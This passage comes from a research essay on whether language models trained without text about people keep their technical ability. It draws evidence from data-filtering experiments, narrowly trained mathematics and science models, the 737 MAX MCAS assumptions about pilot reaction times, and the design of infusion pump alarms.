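| Topics chosen for both | 5.1% | 47.8 | 56.2 | 31.4 |
| FineWeb-Edu filter | 1.3% | 47.9 | 56.0 | 34.3 |
| DCLM-fasttext filter | 4.4% | 50.7 | 59.0 | 33.4 |

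The mixture chosen for MMLU comes closest to an experiment on removing social text, because it cut Social Life to almost nothing. The model's SocialIQA score fell by only 1.1 points, which is about 7% of its margin above the one-in-three chance level. But models trained on the two mixtures with slightly more Social Life than the original scored even lower, at 47.6 and 47.8. Either this topic contributes little to SocialIQA scores or the differences are mostly noise. Noise is quite likely, because SocialIQA accuracy doesn't reliably distinguish between corpora for models of this size.

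HellaSwag scores changed more. The mixture chosen for MMLU lowered them by 4.8 points, but it also removed nearly all text on sport and most text on homes and hobbies. The mixture chosen for HellaSwag contained much more of both. HellaSwag is about everyday scenes, so training on text about repairing a chair or playing volleyball may help more than training on text about getting on with friends.

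Text format might matter as much as topic. The DCLM-fasttext filter increased the share of comment sections, creative writing and speech transcripts in the corpus, and the model trained on the filtered text had the highest SocialIQA score in the table. However, a model trained on a mixture of formats chosen for MMLU scored almost as well, 50.6, with very little creative writing and almost no transcripts in its data. That mixture had a slightly larger share of personal blogs and comment sections than the original corpus, which may have provided some of the same information.

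These mixtures can't show how much ability a model would lose after a full removal. The mixture chosen for MMLU dropped most pages about friendship and family, but it also increased the share of science and technology from 4.1% to 26.3% and had more text on politics, health and crime. If text on politics, health and crime also teaches a model how people behave, the model's SocialIQA score might not fall even if the text labelled Social Life was valuable.

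### Training on dialogue alone

Other researchers have trained small models mostly or entirely on dialogue. Much of this work is connected to the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on text similar in amount and kind to what a child might encounter. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports on one round.

*BabyReasoningBench* (2026) tests two such models, both trained on speech addressed to children. One had ten times as much training text as the other. The 19 tasks are based on classic experiments in developmental psychology. Some test theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or know. In a typical theory-of-mind experiment, a child has to predict where someone will look for a toy after another person has secretly moved it.

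Both models did poorly overall. With more training text, performance improved on several tasks about causes and physical events, but tasks that required working out other people's beliefs or what a speaker means beyond the literal words remained difficult. Reading only conversation evidently didn't teach these small models much about other minds. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about communication, and finds that reinforcement learning inspired by child development wasn't enough either.

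These results don't show that a model doesn't need dialogue. Both models in *BabyReasoningBench* may be too weak to show a loss, and neither was compared with a model trained on the same amount of text without dialogue. Speech to young children may also be a poor source for this ability, because it often consists of naming objects and giving simple instructions. Novels, in which characters misunderstand one another, might teach it better. Testing this would require removing novels from the training data of a model that can already pass such tests, which none of these studies did.

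### An image model trained without people

The closest example of removing people from training data comes from image generation. In *GLIDE*, Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) introduced an OpenAI model that generates pictures from written descriptions. They worried that people would use it to make fake photographs for disinformation, so they withheld their main 3.5-billion-parameter model. Instead, they released a 300-million-parameter version after removing pictures of people, violent images and two common hate symbols from its training data.

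To build the filter for people, they labelled several thousand images by hand and trained a classifier, setting its threshold to miss fewer than 1% of the images containing people. An early version missed some people in poor light or partly hidden behind objects, but using a more detailed image model fixed the cases they had noticed. They checked the final filter on 1,024 new images and found no missed people.

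A filter that missed people in three of every thousand images would still have about a 5% chance of passing that check. The full dataset contained several hundred million images, so around a million pictures of people could have remained. Even so, when Nichol and colleagues tried to get the model to draw people, it never produced a recognisable human. At this size, at least, any pictures that remained were too few for the model to learn to draw people.

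The filtered model also did worse on some images unrelated to people. Nichol and colleagues compared it with a model of the same size trained on their full dataset. Both could often produce realistic pictures, but the unfiltered model was much better at unusual combinations, such as a hedgehog using a calculator. It also drew more faithful versions of an orange triangle and a recycling symbol, although the filters weren't meant to remove either.

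Nichol and colleagues suspect that the smaller dataset caused the trouble with symbols. Another possible cause is that the two models were trained on largely different images. The released model's images came from a new collection, while the other model used the data behind DALL·E, an earlier OpenAI image generator. Because of this difference, the comparison can't show how much of the damage came from removing images of people.

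The removal also left some information about people in the training data, which is the kind of leak Christiano expected. When Nichol and colleagues asked for "toys for girls", the model produced more pink toys and stuffed animals than when they asked for "toys for boys". It also tended to draw church-like buildings when they asked for a religious place. The filter examined only the images, so the captions could still mention girls and boys, and photographs of toys and buildings reflect the customs of the people who made them.

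Nichol and colleagues recovered some of the missing ability by combining the filtered model with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption and was trained on unfiltered images. The combination could produce some recognisable facial expressions. But combining CLIP with another public image generator gave roughly the same quality, so the filtered model had not made such pictures noticeably easier to produce.

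Removing people from text would be harder than removing them from photographs, because it is less clear which text is about people. GLIDE also only generates images, so its failure to draw a face is weak evidence about whether a language model trained without text about people could still write good code or explain chemistry.

### The balance of women and men in DALL·E 2

A much narrower filter can also change how a model represents people. OpenAI removed violent and sexual images from the training data for DALL·E 2, GLIDE's successor, but kept other pictures of people. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* compares two matched GLIDE models, one trained on the original dataset and one on the filtered version. When prompted for pictures of "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more men than women, and the filtered model produced almost only men.

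OpenAI then counted words in the captions and found that the filters had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and that of "man" by 6%, so the ratio of "woman" to "man" fell by about 9%. The company suggests that the original images may have shown women in sexual contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers may have been biased too. Its *DALL·E 3 System Card* mentions both possibilities. The classifiers removed about 5% of the dataset. Most of the removed images didn't break the company's rules, because OpenAI had set the classifiers to catch nearly all the harmful ones.

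The change in the captions seems too small to explain a shift to almost only men. But it is an average over hundreds of millions of captions, and the filters may have affected pictures of women at work more strongly. The size of the shift is also uncertain, because OpenAI gives no count of the pictures the two models produced. The C4 blocklist creates a similar imbalance in text.

OpenAI corrected most of the imbalance without putting the removed images back. It trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the original dataset or the filtered one, then gave each remaining image a weight:

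weight = probability of the original dataset ÷ probability of the filtered dataset

If the classifier gives an image an 80% chance of coming from the original dataset, its weight is 0.8 ÷ 0.2, so it counts four times as much in training. After this correction, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were within about 1% of their original values. A model fine-tuned with these weights also behaved much more like the unfiltered model on the examples where OpenAI had noticed bias.

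This method works only if the filter leaves enough examples of what it made rarer. OpenAI's filters removed about one in seven mentions of "woman", which left plenty of pictures to give more weight. A developer who removed nearly all text about people would have only a few such documents left. These would probably be unrepresentative, and giving them more weight would partly undo the removal.

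## How far code, mathematics and science text alone can go

Leaving out one source shows what a model loses without it. The reverse experiment is to train a model on only a few technical sources and see what it can still learn. This is closer to what a developer of a restricted model would do.

Many well-known technical models don't show how far technical text alone can go, because their developers started from a general model. Google made Minerva by training its general model PaLM further on mathematics. Llemma, an open model for mathematics, began as Code Llama, which Meta had made from the general model Llama 2. Both started with whatever the general models had learned about language and people. Models trained from scratch on a narrow corpus are better evidence, though a general model may still have written their training data or translated the questions they were given.

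### Geometry learned from computed proofs

AlphaGeometry has the narrowest corpus. In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained it on 100 million geometry proofs that a program had computed. The program drew random figures and applied fixed rules to deduce every fact it could about them. For each fact, it traced back which objects the proof needed, sometimes including objects that the fact itself doesn't mention. For instance, a proof that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles can use the midpoint of the base. About 9 million of the proofs contain such extra points, and the model learned from these proofs to suggest extra points.

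The model has 151 million parameters and a vocabulary of 757 tokens. It proposes a point, the program deduces what follows, and the two alternate until they find a proof or reach a limit. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, which is close to the average for a gold medallist. The program solved 14 alone and 15 when GPT-4, a general model, proposed the points. GPT-4 hadn't been trained on the 100 million proofs, and its general knowledge didn't make up for that, though this result doesn't show that general knowledge is useless in geometry.

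Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) made a nearly matched comparison in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*. They trained two models with about 3 billion parameters on the same computed proofs, one starting from random parameters and the other from a version of Google's Gemini already trained on mathematics. The Gemini-based model predicted the proofs better at first, but its lead was gone after 200 billion tokens, and the two models solved about equally many Olympiad problems. Translating the training proofs from AlphaGeometry's special notation into English also did not change the results.

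So earlier training gave no lasting advantage in this field, or none large enough to show up in a test of 50 problems. The models suggested somewhat different points, however, and solved more problems together than separately. The full AlphaGeometry2 system, which combines several models, solved 42 of the 50, while an average gold medallist would solve about 41.

The developers of a system called TongGeometry computed an even larger collection, extracting 6 billion problems from over 100 million figures, according to *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025). Chervonyi and colleagues list TongGeometry as solving all 30 of the original test problems, though its developers relied on human expertise and existing problem diagrams to generate the training data.

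*AI for Mathematics* (2026), a survey, accurately classes both versions of AlphaGeometry as problem-specific. The first version's notation could express 75% of the Olympiad geometry problems that Trinh and colleagues considered, and the second version's can express 88% of those set from 2000 to 2024. Neither can express problems about inequalities. Problems also have to be translated into the notation. When Chervonyi and colleagues used Gemini to do this, it succeeded on 33 of 44.

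### AlphaProof and the work left to Gemini

AlphaProof handles more of mathematics but depends on more human text. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. They pretrained a 3-billion-parameter model on about 300 billion tokens of public code and mathematics, repeated roughly 50 times. They then fine-tuned it on 300,000 steps from proofs people had written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Finally, during a long period of reinforcement learning, the model tried to prove or disprove some 80 million statements and learned from the attempts that Lean accepted.

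At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest one. AlphaGeometry2 solved the geometry problem. Together, the two systems scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof took two to three days on each problem, far longer than the contestants had.

The proving model learned from code and mathematics, but it relied on Gemini, a general model, for training problems and candidate answers. A specialised version of Gemini translated about 1 million problems from ordinary language into the 80 million Lean statements, writing many versions of each. For questions such as "find all functions", Gemini proposed answers that AlphaProof then tried to prove or refute. Gemini also helped write hundreds of thousands of variants of each hard problem for AlphaProof to practise on. AlphaProof is therefore good evidence that a model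 with narrow pretraining can find difficult proofs, but not that it could have done so without a general model's help.

Gemini's translation mistakes did little harm in training, because AlphaProof could still practise by trying to prove or disprove a mistranslated problem. In the contest, a mistake could have led to a correct proof of the wrong statement, which Lean would have accepted, so experts translated those problems by hand. On a separate set of 50 Olympiad problems, the automatic translator was right 60% of the time on its first attempt, but only a third of the time in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

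AlphaProof was also weakest in combinatorics. With the largest computing budget, it solved 20% of past Olympiad problems in that subject and 76% in number theory. Experts had already translated these problems into Lean, so difficulty understanding the wording can't explain the gap.

In autumn 2026, AI went beyond school contests and solved research problems that had been open for decades. These results came from general models, and there is no matched model trained without text about people, so they don't show how much of this mathematical ability would remain if developers removed that text.

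### A model trained mostly on papers

Science text is much less tidy than formal proofs. *Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a small, carefully chosen corpus could produce a working language model. The Meta model had up to 120 billion parameters and a corpus of 106 billion tokens. Papers made up 83% of the corpus, code 7%, and reference works such as encyclopedias 6.5%. Only 1% came from Common Crawl, which usually supplies much of a general model's training text. The researchers noted that half of PaLM's corpus was social media conversation, which they expected to be of limited use for science.

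Galactica did well for its time. It scored 20.4% on MATH, a set of competition problems, while PaLM scored 8.8% with more than four times as many parameters. On the mathematical parts of MMLU it scored 41.3%, compared with 35.7% for DeepMind's Chinchilla. It also beat two large general models, BLOOM and OPT-175B, on BIG-bench, a broad collection of tasks.

These weren't matched comparisons. Taylor and colleagues added worked solutions to the corpus, with a special marker around the intermediate steps, and included training questions from some existing collections. This could explain part of the lead in mathematics. Users showed that Galactica could write convincing but false scientific articles, and Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days. General models of the period also produced false information, so the failure is weak evidence about the effects of the narrow corpus.

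Galactica's training data also included a lot of text about people. Its 48 million papers presumably include psychology, medicine and economics, and encyclopedias contain many biographies. Its results suggest that a model can be good at science without most ordinary web pages, but they don't show that it could be without text about people.

### Textbooks written by other models

Microsoft's phi models learned mainly from code and artificial textbooks. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained phi-1 on 6 billion tokens of filtered web data and 1 billion tokens of textbooks and exercises written by GPT-3.5. With only 1.3 billion parameters, it solved 50.6% of the programming problems in HumanEval.

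In *Textbooks Are All You Need II*, Li, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) added about 20 billion tokens of new artificial textbooks to the training data for phi-1.5, the successor to phi-1. Models had written all of that data except the 6 billion tokens of code. They also trained one model of the same size on filtered web pages and code, and another on a mixture of all these sources. The table gives the three models' scores in per cent. GSM8K is a set of school word problems, which the models could answer by writing a short program.

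| Training data | SocialIQA | HellaSwag | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages and code | 41.4 | 47.8 | 30.9 | below 3 | 17.2 |
| Artificial textbooks and code | 52.6 | 47.6 | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.1 |
| Both | 53.0 | 48.4 | 37.9 | 44.6 | 41.4 |

phi-1.5's margin above chance on SocialIQA is more than twice that of the model trained on web pages, but its social knowledge still came indirectly from human writing. The developers asked for textbooks on daily activities and theory of mind as well as science, and put samples of web text into the prompts to make the textbooks more varied. The model that wrote the textbooks had itself learned from human text.

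Li, Bubeck and colleagues gave phi-1.5 the start of a story about an AI that has just become self-aware. In the model's continuation, the AI decides to "predict what humans were thinking and feeling" and then explains theory of mind at length. Although phi-1.5 was not trained on ordinary web pages, it still failed on 34 of 86 prompts designed to provoke offensive text. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters failed on 54.

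Filtering by source would miss all this, because synthetic textbooks aren't novels, blogs or chat logs. The dependence also extends beyond phi. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes making textbooks by picking random keywords from Common Crawl and asking a general model such as Mistral-7B to write about them.

Restricting the topics to physics and mathematics would help, but it probably wouldn't solve the problem completely. A model explaining division may write about three children sharing twelve sweets, and a reader learns from this that children expect equal shares. We can't tell from Phi-1.5 how much knowledge would return this way, because its developers deliberately put everyday life into the textbooks. AlphaGeometry's computed proofs avoid this problem because the program can write only what its geometric rules allow.

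### Changing the share of code

None of these systems shows what ordinary text contributes, because their developers changed several things at once. Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025), in *To Code, or Not to Code?*, trained six models with 470 million parameters on 200 billion tokens each and varied only the mixture of code and text. The table gives the scores of three of them as percentages of the text-only model's scores.

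| Share of code | Reasoning in ordinary language | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | +3.4% | −3.4% |
| 75% | Little change | −31% |
| 100% | −18.3% | −86% |

Scores on programming tests rose steadily with the share of code, and the model trained on code alone did best. At least at this size, a model didn't need ordinary text to write short programs, and that text may only have taken the place of more code in training.

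The code-only model's loss in reasoning may be worse than it looks, because these percentages don't correct for guessing. If the text-only model averaged 50% and guessing scored 35%, a relative fall of 18.3% would lower the average to about 41% and remove roughly three fifths of the margin above chance.

In *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) ran a similar experiment with models of 374 million parameters. They trained five models on each mixture of code and other text, so their results depend less on chance than most in this field. More code helped the models turn English sentences into logical formulas. It also helped with arithmetic, but when the total amount of training data was fixed, the benefit peaked at 40% to 50% code.

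More code made the models worse at general knowledge and at working out what people mean. In one test question, someone who is asked "But aren't you afraid?" replies that sharks never attack anybody, and the model has to decide whether this means yes or no. Scores on such questions fell even when the researchers added code without reducing the amount of ordinary text, so a shortage of text can't fully explain the drop. The models were small, however, and a larger one might have the capacity for both skills.

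Even the code-only training data contained some English, because Petty and colleagues left in the comments where programmers describe what their code should do. They suspect that pairing code with plain descriptions is part of why training on code helps with other tasks. If so, a developer who removed comments to hide information about people might also lose some of that benefit, but the researchers didn't test this.

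### Formal data before ordinary text

Code can also prepare a model to learn from text. Aryabumi and colleagues trained a model on 200 billion tokens of code, then on 200 billion tokens that were 90% text. It scored 8.8% higher on reasoning than a model trained on 400 billion tokens of text, even though it was trained on less than half as much ordinary text.

More recent work replaces the code with data that has no human content, such as strings of correctly nested brackets. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that training on data from simple procedures can improve later learning of language, code and informal mathematics, and that the benefit lasts through fine-tuning. Different procedures improved different skills. *Logic Before Language* (2026) applies the idea to formal derivations, which are chains of logical steps, and cautions that researchers have often tested such methods only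 at small scale.

This is mildly encouraging for a developer who wants to remove text about people. Some of what a model learns from ordinary text may be general skills, such as tracking what refers to what, and artificial data might teach these instead. But both papers use formal data mainly to prepare a model for ordinary text, and neither method was designed to produce a capable model without it.

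### Formal questions and loose requests

Narrow training works best when the question is already in a formal language and a program can check the answer. AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof had both advantages, and a wrong guess wasted only computing time, though a proof that passes the check may still be hard for a person to follow. The protein models that Maiwald and colleagues trained needed no prose either, since their questions and answers are both strings of amino acids.

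Most requests don't come with a precise specification. A bakery owner might ask for a program that divides the weekend shifts fairly. A model trained on code could probably write it if the owner specified that everyone must work the same number of Sundays. But "fairly" might instead mean equal hours, or fewer early starts for the baker with a newborn. Checking that the program assigns Sundays equally doesn't show whether the owner wanted that.

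A general model could translate such requests and pass them to a restricted one, much as Gemini did for AlphaProof, but translation errors would limit the whole system. Suppose the general model translated 60% of requests correctly and the restricted model solved 58% of correctly stated problems, which is AlphaProof's best overall score on past Olympiad problems. If the two steps failed independently, only about 35% of requests would lead to a proof of the right statement. Some mistranslated requests would also produce valid proofs, and the user might not notice that they proved the wrong statement.

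A better translator would reduce these errors, but Chervonyi and colleagues point out that translating into formal language takes considerable background knowledge and problem-solving skill. A translator for hard technical problems might therefore need both expertise in the subject and an understanding of people, as might a second model that checks answers for harm.

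## How much engineering, medicine and science depend on knowledge of people

Some technical problems involve no people. Designing a cooling plate for a satellite's computer, for example, requires knowledge of heat and metals, and a model trained without text about people might do it as well as any other. But many technical designs work only if someone behaves as the designer expects, and the specification may represent that person with a single number or leave them out.

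### The flight-control system of the Boeing 737 MAX

The engines of the 737 MAX tended to push its nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added MCAS, software that pushes the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the wing's angle to the oncoming air. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the sensor gave false readings and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

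*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), lists four assumptions Boeing made when assessing this danger. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement and could override it with the normal controls, and that doing so would not take exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately adjust the aircraft to relieve any heavy force on the controls, and that they would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised. Boeing based these assumptions on guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and used them for all its models. It rated an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", the second lowest of four levels of severity.

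Boeing had pilots try the failure in a simulator, but the test moved only the stabiliser and didn't reproduce the false sensor reading. In the accident flights, the false reading also made the captain's control column shake, which warns of a stall, and set off warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews therefore had to interpret several alarms at once instead of the one clear symptom the simulator pilots had faced.

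An international team of regulators traced how the assessment used a reaction time. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), FAA guidance often allows one second for a pilot to recognise a fault and three more to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so the expected movement was:

0.27 × (1 + 3) = 1.08 degrees

A pilot should have been able to correct that easily. But the guidance was written for test pilots, who know which fault is coming and how to respond. The reviewers found no studies supporting the figures, and a NASA study had measured much longer times among airline pilots, even for events they expected. The first automatic movement on the Lion Air flight lasted ten seconds, long enough to move the stabilizer about 2.7 degrees.

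A more accurate estimate of pilots' reaction time would still not have described what the crews did next. The Lion Air crew countered more than 20 automatic movements over six minutes without switching the system off. The Ethiopian crew apparently switched it off, but by then the aircraft was badly out of balance and they had to keep pulling on the controls. They seem to have switched it back on about half a minute before the crash. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had met the same fault and landed safely.

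The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. They included requiring manufacturers to consider how every possible combination of alerts might affect a pilot's response, and developing reliable ways to test assumptions about pilots. The NTSB also asked for cockpit systems that show crews which action to take first.

A restricted model could have done part of this work. Tracing which warnings a faulty sensor sets off requires knowledge of wiring and software, and a model might do it more thoroughly than Boeing did. But unless it was told, it would have no reason to think that pilots could find six true warnings harder to act on than one.

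### Reaction times and other tabulated facts

Engineers can look up some facts about people without understanding people in general. A table of arm lengths helps them place a switch within reach, and a table of hearing thresholds helps them set the volume of an alarm. A developer could give a restricted model such tables and leave out novels, diaries and news. This would work best for body sizes, which stay the same even in an emergency.

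Reaction times depend much more on the situation. The first row of the table comes from the 737 MAX assessment, and the other rows use figures collected in *Human Factors Information and Processes* (Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz, 2024), a review for the FAA.

| Situation | Time to respond |
|---|---|
| Unwanted stabiliser movement, as assumed for the 737 MAX | 4 seconds |
| Alert that needs immediate action, in simulators | 8 to 11 seconds |
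| Instruction to avoid a collision, in a simulator | 1 to 7 seconds |
| The same, after a 40-second warning | Under 2 seconds |
| Autopilot unexpectedly stops a descent | 18 seconds on average |
| Birds disable both engines, as estimated by investigators | 35 seconds |

The 18-second average covers only the 7 of 16 pilots who worked out what the autopilot was doing. The other 9 never did, so the average leaves out the most important result.

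To use this table, an engineer must decide which row most resembles the new fault. That takes judgement about what will surprise people, what they will notice first and what they are likely to think has gone wrong. Cardosi and colleagues warn that the more specific a response time is, the less it applies to other situations. They also find that no existing method or source of data reliably predicts how pilots will behave in actual operations.

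However, knowledge of people does not guarantee good judgement. Boeing's engineers had a lifetime of experience with people and still relied on the four-second figure, even though the company had evidence against it. House Transportation Committee Democrats (2020) found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to the fault in a simulator, and had called the result "catastrophic". CBS News dates the test data to 2012 and reports that six internal documents mentioned the outcome.

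The overconfidence continued after the first crash. AINonline's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) quotes the committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, on an FAA analysis made afterwards. The agency concluded that 99 of 100 crews could follow its new instructions and respond correctly within ten seconds, and it let the aircraft keep flying.

Congress responded in 2020 with a law that will require manufacturers to use realistic pilot response times once the FAA has issued the necessary regulations. In GAMA's *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), an industry working group found there was still no guidance on how to validate a hazard assessment's assumptions about crews. An FAA advisory committee saw an "urgent need" for experiments on how alerts should direct a crew's attention (FAA REDAC, 2024).

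Safety findings still depend on what pilots can do. In October 2026, the FAA decided that a navigation software fault in the 737 MAX posed no risk, partly because pilots "retain full control of the aircraft" (Brooks, 2026, *FAA Finds No Risk with 737 MAX Software*). That may be reasonable, since a navigation fault gives a crew more time than a sudden dive does, but judging whether it is requires predicting what the crew will notice.

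### An alarm for an infusion pump

Medical devices raise the same problem on a smaller scale. An infusion pump pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. If the tube is blocked, the pump keeps pushing, the pressure rises and an alarm should sound. The delay is roughly:

delay = extra fluid the tube holds at the alarm pressure ÷ flow rate

Suppose the tube stretches to hold an extra 0.5 millilitres before the alarm sounds. At 5 millilitres an hour, the delay is 6 minutes. At 1 millilitre an hour it is 30 minutes, which could be dangerous if the drug is keeping up the patient's blood pressure. Halving the alarm pressure would roughly halve both delays, so a designer who considered only the physics might choose the lowest pressure the sensor can measure reliably.

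A patient who bends an arm can also raise the pressure and set off the alarm. If a nurse hears 10 alarms in a shift at the higher setting and 40 at the lower one, and 2 are real in either case, then 95% of the alarms at the lower setting are false. The nurse may start to silence them before looking, so the more sensitive setting could delay help.

The table divides the design task by the kind of knowledge it needs.

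| Requirement | Physics and electronics | Facts from a table | Judgement about behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a blocked tube | Pressure, flow and sensor error | How soon a missed dose harms a patient | How many false alarms staff will tolerate |
| Make the alarm audible | Loudness at a given distance | Hearing thresholds by age | Whether a tired nurse will notice it during another task |
| Show what is wrong | Brightness and power use | Legible letter sizes; how common colour blindness is | Whether the nurse will read the message or just press a button |
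| Allow staff to silence it | A timer that restarts the sound | Finger size and strength | Whether someone will silence it and then forget the patient |
| Keep working without mains power | Battery capacity and wear | Usual length of a trip between wards | Whether anyone will plug the pump in again |

Physics alone meets more of these requirements than one might expect. In open space, sound falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so an alarm of 70 decibels at one metre is about 58 decibels at four. A restricted model could calculate that and compare it with a table of ward noise, but it would struggle with the last column.

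The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes a similar division in *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016). It lists the hazards that risk analysis has traditionally covered, such as heat, electric current and toxic chemicals, which mostly don't depend on how anyone uses the device. It then adds hazards that arise from use. A noisy room can make one alarm hard to tell from another, and a nurse may reach for the wrong pump if several models stand side by side. A control knob that turns the opposite way from older ones can lead to mistakes even if it works perfectly.

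The FDA advises manufacturers to change the device itself where they can, because this usually works better than a new label or more training. Designers therefore have to consider how people will use the device, rather than leave that to the writers of the manual.

### Trials, treatment and epidemics

Medical research also has to allow for people's behaviour, even when the question is about chemistry. Patients who know they have received a new painkiller may report less pain because they expect it to work, and doctors who know which patients received it may rate them as healthier. Researchers therefore give the comparison group a placebo, a treatment that looks the same but has no active ingredient, and don't tell patients or doctors who received which.

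A restricted model could follow blinding as a fixed rule but might not notice when it had failed. For example, if the drug causes a dry mouth and the placebo does not, many patients will guess which they are taking, even though the paperwork shows a properly blinded trial.

Patients also skip doses. Suppose a drug cuts the rate of heart attacks from 10% to 6% among people who take it, but only 70% of the treated group do. The rate in that group will be:

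(0.7 × 6%) + (0.3 × 10%) = 7.2%

If only 70% of the patients assigned a drug in a trial take it, the measured benefit shrinks from 4 percentage points to 2.8, and the trial needs roughly twice as many patients to detect it. A model that is given the 70% can calculate this with arithmetic alone. Predicting that share for a new drug that causes nausea and must be taken four times a day is harder.

Analysing only the patients who took their pills can be badly misleading. In the Coronary Drug Project, an American trial of heart drugs, about 15% of the men who took most of their placebo pills died within five years, compared with about 28% of those who took fewer. The pills did nothing, so the two groups must have differed in other ways, perhaps in health or habits. An analyst who didn't suspect such differences would conclude that a useless drug saved lives.

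In a simple epidemic model, the number of people each patient infects is:

contacts per day × chance of infection per contact × days infectious

If a patient has 10 contacts a day, a 5% chance of infecting each one and 5 infectious days, they infect 2.5 people on average and the epidemic grows. If people cut their contacts to 4 a day, the average falls to 1 and the epidemic stops growing. Biology largely determines how long a patient is infectious, and researchers can survey people about last month's contacts. But next month's contacts depend on whether people are frightened, trust official advice and can afford to stay at home. A published forecast may also change what they do.

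### Whether specialists could supply the missing knowledge

These cases may show that technical work depends on knowledge of people only at a few points, which specialists can cover. Most of the work on an aircraft or a pump is mechanics, electronics and software. Human factors is already a separate profession, and the FDA suggests including a human factors specialist in the team that looks for possible failures. If so, a restricted model could design the pump, a specialist could supply the facts about people that the model lacked, and tests with nurses would catch what both had overlooked. Human engineers need those tests too, so the restricted model might be at little disadvantage compared with them.

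The opposite reading is that nobody can list the necessary facts in advance. The FDA recommends tests with realistic users partly because many errors "cannot be anticipated until device use is simulated and observed". Human factors experts were available for the 737 MAX, but someone first had to notice that its MCAS software raised a question for them. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that nobody had marked MCAS as needing their extra attention, so nobody designed tests of how crews would cope with it.

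Testing doesn't completely solve this, because someone has to choose realistic conditions. Boeing's simulator test included pilots but left out the alarms. Tests can also be biased. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of pilot reaction times during the aircraft's recertification.

The cases support the first reading for body sizes, hearing and other stable facts, and the second for alarms, emergencies and anything else that depends on what a person believes is happening. They are weaker evidence of how often each kind of problem comes up, because accident investigations and safety guidance concentrate on designs where people matter, and nobody investigates the thousands of working brackets and circuits whose design required no knowledge of their users.

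### An experiment to measure the dependence

No published matched comparison appears to have measured how much engineering, medical or scientific ability a model loses when it is trained without text about people. Galactica's science scores are not enough to determine this loss, because exam questions rarely require judgments about people, such as whether a nurse will hear an alarm.

A direct test would compare three models trained for the same number of steps. The first would train on a full corpus, the second on that corpus without text about people, and the third on that corpus with an equal amount of randomly chosen text removed, to control for corpus size. The models would have to be large enough for the unfiltered one to do real design work, and researchers would need to repeat each training run.

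Each model would then attempt tasks with no user, such as the cooling plate, tasks that need only tabulated facts, and tasks like the pump alarm. The researchers would state every task precisely, so that the restricted model wouldn't fail just because it misunderstood a casual request. Engineers would check each design without knowing which model produced it, and nurses or pilots would try the best designs in a simulator.

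Varying the help the models get would be the most informative part of the experiment. In one condition, the models would work alone, and in another they would have a handbook of facts about people. In a third, a specialist would answer their questions but volunteer nothing. In the last, the specialist would review every design without being asked.

If the handbook closed most of the gap between the full and restricted models, the dependence on knowledge of people would be narrow. If the gap closed only when the specialist reviewed everything, the restricted model's main weakness would be failing to identify which questions to put to the specialist. If the full model identified 80% of the serious hazards and the restricted model 60%, about 80 tasks per model would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming one hazard per task and separate tasks for each model. Writing those tasks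 would cost much less than training the models.

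## Whether explaining a result requires a model of the reader

A nurse learning to use a new infusion pump needs different information from the engineer who repairs it. Choosing what to tell each of them requires some idea of what they already know. A restricted model might lack this even if it could design an excellent pump. How much this matters depends on who receives the model's answers and whether they need to understand them.

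### What a good explanation leaves out

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) reviews research in philosophy and psychology on how people explain things. One finding is that people usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another. Someone who asks why a program labelled a picture as a spider may be wondering why it didn't choose "beetle". "It has eight legs" answers that question, because beetles have six, but it doesn't help someone who was thinking of an octopus.

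When people explain an event, they also leave out most of its causes, and what they leave out depends on the listener. In an experiment by Slugoski and colleagues, participants read a police report about George, who had been charged with assault after a school fight, and then explained the assault to a listener. Some believed the listener already knew about George, and others believed the listener knew how the fight had started. Participants tended to mention whatever they thought the listener didn't know. Tim Miller concludes that an AI system also needs a theory of mind to explain things well in conversation.

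The review concentrates on everyday explanations, so its conclusions may apply less well to science. Explaining may also require only a little theory of mind. Alison Cawsey's early program EDGE recorded which facts a user knew and how expert the user seemed. It updated this record by asking questions and tracking requests for clarification, then adjusted its explanations. Cawsey tried it on only a few people, without a formal comparison, but a restricted model could presumably keep a similar record.

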